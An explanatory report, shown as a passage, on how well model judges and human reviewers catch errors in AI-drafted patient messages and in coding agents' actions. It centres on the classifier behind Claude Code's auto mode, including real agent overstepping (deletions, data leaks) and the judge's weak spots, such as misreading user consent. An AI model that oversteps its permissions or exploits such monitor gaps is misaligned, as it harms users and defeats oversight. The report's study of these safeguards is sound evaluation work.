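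I do not expect a clinic to match the results in the best row, because a language model wrote the scenarios, medical students reviewed only about 10% of them, and real charts are much messier than a table with 20 clean fields. In tests on real patient data, the trained models found most of the hazards defined by fixed rules, but false alarms remained a problem. Khosravi and colleagues call the models research prototypes that need a physician's oversight.

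Performance also falls when the policy or language changes. *UniGuard* (2026) added written safety policies to the training data of a small classifier. The classifier's score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test with similar policies but barely changed on two others. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested 20 safeguard models in English and Southeast Asian languages. When classifying responses, the models' average score across all thresholds was lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, by 5.7 points on general material and 5.8 points on one set of culturally specific material. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, also found the highest scores in English, where one model reached 98.56. A clinic with many Tamil-speaking patients therefore needs to measure the miss rate for Tamil separately.

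### Model judges

A model judge gets the policy as text, so the clinic can change a rule without retraining the judge. For the dose rule, the judge's prompt would contain the rule, the draft, the patient's medication list and an instruction to decide whether the draft complies.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply policies supplied in this way. The researchers wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule the conversation broke. The first policy had about 16 independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed similar rules using invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases under the first, second and third policies. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model built to apply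 custom policies, did so in 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%.

This test is harsher than the clinic's, because a typical conversation broke about six rules and one mistake made the whole answer wrong, while a clinic mostly needs to know whether a draft broke any serious rule. But the drop between the first two levels still matters, because real policies have many exceptions. A hospital's dose rule might have an exception for insulin, which some patients adjust themselves within a range that a doctor has set.

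GPT-5.5 sometimes made the kind of error a keyword filter makes, treating a statement that the chatbot had denied, or attributed to someone else, as the chatbot's own advice. A judge with this fault could flag "do not take two tablets" as an instruction to take two.

Checking one rule at a time sometimes helps. With the relevant parts of the policy already organised, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% on the policies with exceptions, and GPT-5.5's rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. But GPT-5.5's score fell from 54.0% to 47.8% on the independent rules. For a few rules that protect patients from serious harm, a separate call for each seems worth trying, although it costs more and the clinic would have to test it on its own policy.

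### How often judges agree with people

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, with two human raters. The model and both raters each accepted or rejected the same 60 answers from a marketing chatbot. Its verdicts matched the first rater's on 80.0% of the answers and the second's on 73.3%.

These percentages look better than they are. Most of the answers were acceptable, so two raters who accepted nearly everything would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

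κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Maiorano's published figures imply these counts for the judge and the first rater.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 48 | 12 | 60 |

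The judge accepted 73.3% of the answers and the first rater accepted 80%. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both accept 58.7% and both reject 5.3%, for a chance agreement of 64%. They actually agreed on 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.444. With the second rater, chance agreement is 68.7% and observed agreement is 73.3%, so kappa is 0.149.

By the same arithmetic, the judge rejected 8 of the 12 answers that the first rater rejected and 3 of the 6 that the second rejected, which is closer to a catch rate. These samples are tiny, and the raters are an unreliable standard, since their kappa with each other was 0.359 and they both rejected only four answers. If a clinic's doctors disagreed this much about what makes a reply acceptable, a better judge wouldn't help much until the clinic gave it a narrower question.

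The judge also saw only the text. The chatbot's automated tests had failed 20 of the 60 answers, 16 because they were too slow and 4 because of other faults, such as a wrong internal route. The judge accepted 9 of the slow answers and all 4 with other faults. But it rejected 9 of the 40 answers that the tests had passed, for problems the tests had missed, such as truncated text and invented product features.

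### How many planted errors judges find

Agreement with people is an indirect measure, since people miss errors too. A more direct method is to plant known errors and count how many the judge finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 research manuscripts containing 145 errors that the study had verified as detectable. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary instruction to review the paper, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers and descriptions of figures.

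Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Given only the text and the ordinary instruction, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the numbers that contradicted a figure elsewhere in the manuscript. Qwen found 1% of the contradictory numbers. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them.

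Peer review is a much broader task than checking a dose, so the 12.1% figure doesn't predict the clinic's results. The contradictory numbers are the closest match, since a wrong dose also conflicts with a number somewhere else. A prompt that tells the judge exactly what to compare, such as "Compare every amount in this reply with the medication list", should work better than "Check that this reply is safe", though the clinic would have to measure how many extra false alarms it causes.

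Newer models probably do better, but Alharbi didn't test any. Some indirect evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that letting GPT-5.5 reason for longer made little difference on independent rules but raised the average matching score by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 points on the invented ones. Longer reasoning may also help with cross-checking two distant passages, but that is a guess because the task is different. A clinic can test it by planting wrong doses in its own old drafts.

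### What a flag is worth

Suppose the clinic's automated check catches 90% of seriously wrong drafts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Each month it flags 90 of the 100 seriously wrong drafts and misses 10. It also flags 198 of the other 9,900. Of the 288 drafts it flags, 90, or 31%, are seriously wrong.

The share is this low because only one draft in 100 here is seriously wrong. Two of the measured results for medication checks show how quickly the numbers change.

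| Check | Wrong drafts flagged | Harmless drafts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong drafts | Wrong drafts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed check, 90% and 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 |
| Trained Qwen3-14B, 96.0% and 7.2% | 96 | 713 | 12% | 4 |
| Untrained ShieldGemma-2B, 89.1% and 56.4% | 89 | 5,584 | 1.6% | 11 |

The last two rows probably overstate false alarms, because Khosravi and colleagues designed about half of their safe cases to look risky, and most messages to a clinic don't look risky. But the comparison is still useful. The trained model misses six fewer wrong drafts than the assumed check and flags 515 more harmless ones. At the Dutch clinicians' pace, handling the flags would take about 12 hours a month with the assumed check and 34 with the trained model.

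A better drafting model would make each flag less informative. If it cut the number of seriously wrong drafts from 100 to 10, the assumed check would flag 9 of those 10 along with about 200 harmless drafts. Only 4% of the flags would be justified, and a clinician who had dismissed the last twenty flags might not read the next flagged draft carefully.

### Errors that pass every check

Omissions are hard to catch because most rules apply to what a draft contains. A reply that correctly confirms a blood thinner's dose but leaves out a warning about bleeding would pass the dose rule. The clinic can make some omissions testable, for example by requiring a fixed warning in every reply about a blood thinner. This works only for omissions that someone has anticipated.

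Even a perfect comparison of a reply with the patient's record can miss an error if the record is incomplete. If another hospital prescribed warfarin and the clinic's chart doesn't list it, a reply recommending ibuprofen can pass a check for drug interactions. Software can stop the reply when the medication list is empty and no clinician has confirmed that it should be, but it can't catch a single drug missing from an otherwise complete list.

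The generator and the judge can also share a mistake. If both have learned the same outdated maximum dose, the generator will write it and the judge will approve it. Suppose 40 of the clinic's 100 wrong drafts come from mistakes that both models learned. A judge that catches 95% of the other 60 but only 10% of those 40 will stop 61 of the 100. A test with planted errors could easily measure its catch rate as nearly 95%, because whoever planted the errors knew they were wrong, and there is no particular reason the judge would have learned them as facts. These figures are invented, but the same bias would affect any clinic that tests its judge only on planted errors.

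Using a judge from another developer should help, though probably less than it appears to, since different models learn from much of the same public text. Maiorano used a stronger model from the same family as the chatbot and acknowledged that this only partly addressed the problem. Zhang and colleagues had three other models check each model-written policy, then had experts review a sample. For a maximum dose, the clinic can more simply have code look the number up in a maintained drug reference.

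## How well people catch errors in generated work

Human review could stop some drafts that pass every automated check, because a clinician may know about the warfarin that another hospital prescribed or may have read that a maximum dose has changed. To find out how many it stops, the clinic has to give its clinicians drafts with known errors and count how many they correct.

### Four errors among 18 drafts

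In Biro and colleagues' 2025 study, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, 20 practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-generated replies to fictitious patients, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

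PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts on average. Each error got past at least 13 of them. Only five dealt with the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. If the clinic's own clinicians did no better, they would stop about 33 of its 100 seriously wrong drafts each month and send the other 67.

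Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, some must have edited a draft without correcting its error. A clinic's edit rate therefore doesn't measure how often its staff catch mistakes. The physicians' own impressions were no more reliable, since 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

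The estimate of how well physicians check drafts is rough because the study included only 20 physicians and four errors. Physicians may also read more carefully when a real patient is waiting. The study had no group that answered the same messages without drafts. Some of these physicians might have overlooked the blood clot in their own replies too, so it is unclear how much the drafts misled them.

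### Wrong advice in a randomised trial

A trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested the effect of wrong advice more directly. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unmodified, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

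Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the reasoning on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%, an adjusted gap of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

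These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the raw loss on the cases with wrong advice was about 23 points for reasoning and 29 points for the leading diagnosis.

The comparison group had correct advice, so part of the gap may come from help that the other group didn't get, and the trial can't show that wrong advice was worse than no advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy well below the baseline. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the Pakistani trial also had no untrained group. The course may have helped somewhat, though it clearly didn't fully protect the physicians from wrong advice.

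### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer can miss an error because of automation bias, anchoring, fatigue, the rarity of errors or loss of skill. These causes are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not work for another. The evidence from generative AI is also much better for some causes than for others.

The Pakistani trial is fairly direct evidence of automation bias with a language model. The largest effects, though, come from a mammogram study that did not use generative AI. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.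 That error rate in the later suggestions is far higher than a product in clinical use would have, so these figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for routine screening.

People also rely too heavily on advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. The clinic might therefore still have the problem if a junior colleague wrote the drafts.

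Reviewers can also be misled when an automated check fails to flag an error. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests a risk for clinics whose software highlights suspicious sentences. Clinicians may read the sentences without highlights less carefully than they would have read an unmarked draft.

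Anchoring is the influence of an early suggestion on a later judgment. It can affect even people who have no particular trust in the machine. Xu and colleagues tested this in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, reports that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. The effect appeared even among physicians and was particularly strong when the AI's explanation came first. Clinicians who open a message with a finished draft beneath it also see a suggested answer before forming their own.

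Fatigue plausibly makes reviewers miss more errors, but there is less direct evidence for this. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue," in which people supervising coding agents stop paying close attention to what they approve after many permission requests. Much of the evidence about these agents comes from users' own reports. Showing the effect in a clinic would require comparing the share of errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

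Rare errors are a problem even for an alert reviewer. Signal detection theory gives the point at which a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost should stop a draft:

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of drafts that are harmful, and L is the strength of the evidence, measured as how many times more likely the signs the reviewer sees are in a harmful draft than in a harmless one. If passing a harmful draft and stopping a harmless one are equally bad, L must exceed 14/4, or 3.5, to justify stopping a draft in the Baltimore study, where 4 of 18 drafts were wrong. At the clinic, where 1 draft in 100 is seriously wrong, L must exceed 99, so a reviewer would need evidence about 28 times as strong.

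Missing a serious error is worse than checking a harmless draft again. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold at the clinic drops to about 1, and the reviewer should stop any draft that looks even slightly more like a bad one than a good one. However, a clinician feels the burden of an unnecessary check immediately and may never hear about a missed error.

Biro and colleagues suggested that physicians had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were reliable, but they did not test this. Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in the clinic. They affected 22% of the drafts in the Baltimore study, half of the cases for the misled group in Pakistan, and 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. Reviewers could therefore catch less than a third of errors in a queue where 99 of 100 drafts contain no serious error.

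Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, which Mitchell and her co-authors apply to AI agents. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators lose practice and awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The best clinical evidence again comes from a system that generates no text. Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced software that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. Sánchez reports that experienced doctors working without the software found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

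Nobody has yet shown the same loss among clinicians who review drafted messages, but it seems plausible. Clinicians who no longer write replies get less practice at deciding what a reply should contain, which is the skill they need to notice an omission.

### Where review removed most errors

*For the record* reports that human review reduced the share of dictated medical notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes by 144 physicians at two American health organisations. An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note. The study examined each note at three stages, so it also shows who removed the errors.

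| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After a professional transcriptionist edited it | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physician reviewed and signed it | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

Transcriptionists' editing cut the number of errors by 91%, and physicians' review cut the remaining errors by 49%. These results are much better than those in the Baltimore study, especially for the transcriptionists. Much of the difference is probably because editing was their whole job and transcriptionists normally have the recording to compare with the text. A clinician reviewing a drafted reply has other work to do and no recording of the right answer.

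Many of the errors were also easy to see. The software turned "initiated on lamotrigine therapy" into "initiated on layman will try therapy", which almost any reader would notice. A language model that got the drug wrong would probably write a fluent sentence about another drug. But some of the speech recognition errors were fluent too. In one note, "The patient disagreed with this recommendation" became "The patient did agree with this recommendation". Nothing in the second sentence looks wrong, so only someone who had the recording or was in the room could reliably correct it.

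In one of the published examples, a physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it during review, so the signed note read as an order for regular doses.

Even people whose only task was to find errors missed some. Zhou and colleagues had two annotators mark errors in the same 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary English words.

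Xu's study also suggests that expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice. When the AI gave members of the public a wrong answer with an explanation, their accuracy fell by about 21%, while that of primary care physicians held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. The tasks differed from those in Baltimore and Pakistan, which may explain why the results there seem to conflict with the physicians' steady accuracy here. A physician naming a skin condition knows that the AI has made a claim to accept or reject, but one reading a pleasant reply about a stomach bug must first notice that it contains a diagnosis to question.

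Clinicians also seem more selective in real clinics than in simulations. In one live pilot covered by Hu and colleagues, overall use of the drafts was 17.5%, and clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with minimal or no edits. In another, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, and in example replies they kept the pleasantries but made substantive changes. These results suggest that the physicians in Baltimore, who were replying to invented patients, may have been less demanding than they would be at work. The pilots don't establish a high catch rate, because nobody planted errors to count.

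Review is most valuable when the reviewer has information that the software lacks, as the Dutch clinician did about the stool sample. A family doctor may know that a patient who writes "a bit breathless" never complains. In the clot and ketoacidosis cases, however, the warning signs were in the patient's message, so the clinician's only advantage was medical judgment, which a good model may share.

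### Whether the pair beats the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI outperformed the people, which makes sense if people have trouble telling when the AI is right.

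Trials with language models in medicine fit this pattern. In one that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later trial on treatment decisions, GPT-4 improved physicians' performance, but physicians using it still did no better than the model alone, according to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*.

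However, written cases favour the model because someone has already questioned the patient and chosen the relevant facts, so the physician has no private knowledge to add. The clinic's messages are often vague, and its charts have gaps. The trials are good evidence that a physician can fail to use a model's correct advice, but weak evidence that the clinic should release its model's replies without a physician.

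Combining AI with human reviewers can work well, as in breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading by radiologists or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. It also found a larger share of all the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) with the same specificity of 98.5%, meaning that the same share of healthy women were wrongly flagged.

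Sánchez suggests that such tools help because they point to a particular spot, which the radiologist can inspect easily, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. He calls this a hypothesis, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. If he is right, the clinic could improve review by making drafts easier to check. For example, the screen could show "5 mg, signed 3 March" beside the sentence about the dose, so that the clinician can compare the two numbers without having to remember to check the chart.

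### Software that checks the clinician

The clinic could also have the clinician answer first and use software to look for mistakes. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared both orders. Seventy American physicians worked on up to six written cases in an hour with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered using conventional resources and then gave their answers to the AI. In both groups, the AI then compared the physician's analysis with its own, pointed out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis.

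Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion after giving their own scored 82%, and those who saw it first scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's critique in 52 cases and fell in 12, all but one of them by a single point.

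An AI that sees the physician's answer first can also anchor on it, which makes the AI a poor check on the physician's diagnoses. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. The AI's analysis was meant to be independent, but it included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. The simplest remedy is to have the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, save the result, and then compare the two.

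For patient messages, the reversed arrangement would have the clinician write the reply and software check it for wrong doses, drug interactions and missed warning signs. This keeps clinicians in practice and gives them no draft to rely on, but it loses most of the time that drafting was supposed to save. The clinic might accept that loss for questions about blood thinners but not for questions about parking. The clinic would also have to watch for clinicians who write less carefully because they expect the software to catch their mistakes.

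### Helping reviewers catch more

The obvious remedy for anchoring is for reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, but two studies seem to conflict on whether this helps. In Xu's study, physicians deferred more when the AI's answer came first. In Everett's trial, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. The results may be compatible because Everett's AI was usually right, with an average score of 87% by itself. Deferring to an AI that is usually right raises the average score, even if it makes the AI's occasional mistakes harder to catch.

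The clinic employs reviewers to catch those occasional mistakes, so it has more reason to ask for the clinician's judgment before showing the draft. A short note could replace a full reply. For a message about a swollen leg, the clinician could type "possible clot, see today", and software could then compare the note with the draft. At 30 seconds each, notes for 2,000 higher-risk messages a month would add about 17 hours of work. No trial has yet tested this step on drafted replies, and clinicians in a hurry may type something meaningless to get to the draft.

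Targeted cues have the most direct support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating colored red, amber or green. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The group with cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher in diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

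The interval is wide, and the true gain could be very small. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. More seriously, the traffic light, like a model judge, may do worse on mistakes the models share than on the errors Qazi and colleagues planted. On a shared mistake the light would be green, and a physician who had learned to trust it might check even less than before.

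A cue could also name the problem. Suppose clinicians review the 90 seriously wrong drafts that the clinic's automated check flags, but catch only a third of the errors. They would stop 30 drafts and release 60 that the software had correctly flagged. A flag that reads "The dose is 10 mg in the reply but 5 mg in the chart" should work much better than a red light, because the clinician no longer has to search for the error. This seems to be the easiest improvement for dose errors, although the trial of traffic lights didn't test it.

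General explanations are less promising than flags that point reviewers to a fact that conflicts with the draft, because explanations give reviewers reasons to accept it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing people the AI's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong answers.

Seeding the queue with known errors could offset the effect of errors being rare. If the clinic added 500 drafts with known mistakes to its monthly 10,000, about 6% of the queue would be wrong instead of 1%. If missing an error and stopping a good draft are equally bad, the evidence needed to stop a draft would fall from 99 to about 17 on the scale above. Reviewers would also learn which seeded errors they missed, whereas they rarely hear about their misses now. Reviewing the added drafts would take about 21 hours a month at the Dutch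 clinicians' pace, and the clinic would need a system that reliably stops those drafts from reaching patients. Researchers in Baltimore and Pakistan used known errors to measure how well physicians catch mistakes, and a clinic can use them to audit its reviewers. Whether regular seeding makes people better at catching real errors in generated text is still untested.

Mitchell and her co-authors recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention and giving them work that keeps up their skills. Both ideas follow from older research on automation, but the paper doesn't test them. Rotation might help a tired clinician, but it would do little for one who anchors on the draft even when rested, and it could hurt if the replacement doesn't know the patients. Regular sessions of answering messages without drafts seem a better response to loss of skill, and they would also let the clinic compare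 assisted and unassisted work.

There are also good reasons to expect smaller queues to help, but trials are lacking. A clinician with half as many drafts can spend twice as long on each, but may use the time for something else if the drafts all look fine. Removing low-risk messages is more promising than cutting the queue at random, because it also raises the share of drafts that are seriously wrong. The clinic could test this fairly easily by giving some clinicians a shorter queue for a month, planting the same errors in both queues, and comparing catch rates and false-alarm rates.

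## Human and automated approval of agents' actions compared

The clinicians in these studies judged text and images, but a person supervising an agent judges actions, and an agent can propose hundreds of them in an afternoon. The most direct evidence on this kind of approval comes from coding agents, which write software and run it on a developer's computer. The companies that sell these agents have started using models to approve actions, and they have published error rates.

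Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It originally asked the user before changing any file or running any shell command, a typed instruction that can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. The commit point is the moment the command runs. Users who got tired of answering could turn the prompts off. In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, a middle option in which software approves or blocks the actions. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended running auto mode in isolated environments. In August Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

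### Three tiers and a two-stage judge

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode first sorts each action into one of three tiers. Tier 1 covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and anything the user's settings allow. Auto mode ignores settings so broad that they would let the agent run any code. Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project folder, which developers can inspect and reverse through version control. Actions in both tiers go ahead without a further check. Tier 3 covers everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

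Only Tier 3 actions go to the model judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The judge, which in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the output is "allow", the action runs. If it is "block", the same model gets the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding.

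The judge's policy has more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data outside. It also has consent rules, which treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the judge's decision. It also removes tool outputs, such as the contents of files and web pages, because somebody may have planted instructions in them. A separate probe scans those outputs and warns the agent about anything suspicious. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent supplies a job number, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. However, the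 judge did worse on real cases of overstepping when Anthropic gave it both the explanations and the tool outputs.

A blocked agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it shuts down. In this report's terms, auto mode is fully automated control with escalation after repeated blocks. The escalation protects against an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but not against a single dangerous action that the judge approves, because no one is notified of it.

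### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

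The reasoning stage cuts wrongful blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also releases about one in nine of the overstepping actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because auto mode is useful only if the agent can work for long stretches without interruption. A hospital whose agent deletes records might well accept more wrongful blocks in order to stop more overstepping actions.

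The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30% (95% confidence). The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overstepping that nobody noticed, on which the judge might do worse.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It treated a loosely worded request, or the user's approval of a similar action earlier, as permission for what the agent was about to do. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

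### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared auto mode's judge with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. In each session, the text of one prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands.

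The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one blocked a command that the other allowed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Auto mode blocks | Auto mode allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A workflow that required approval from both the testers and the automated judge would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the judge alone. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the judge allowed, but would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the judge's. The commands that the judge missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so adding human approval may not make up for the judge's misses.

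The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, stopping about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is more direct evidence of fatigue than exists for clinicians, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through quickly from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since they missed about 83% even early in a session.

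### How far the experiment carries

Anthropic sells the product that performed better in this comparison. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but the choice of commands could shift both rates, and commands whose wording reveals the danger suit an automated check that works from text. A developer whose client's database is at stake also has more reason to read a prompt than a tester paid to complete a study with nothing of their own at risk, so 13.6% is probably too low for a careful engineer on a live system, though it is unknown by how much.

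Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode stopped harmless commands in this experiment. The March tests suggest that auto mode rarely does this. The nearest figure for people is that Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be true, but a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so the experiment is much better evidence of careless approval than the approval rate.

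Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they don't show which mode had more harm overall. If the monitoring flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones, for example, about six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would contain serious harm. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task.

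The strongest part of Anthropic's case may be its data on how people respond to repeated approval prompts. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. For many developers, then, the automated judge adds a check where there was none.

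Simon Willison, a software developer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### Outside tests of people and of the judge

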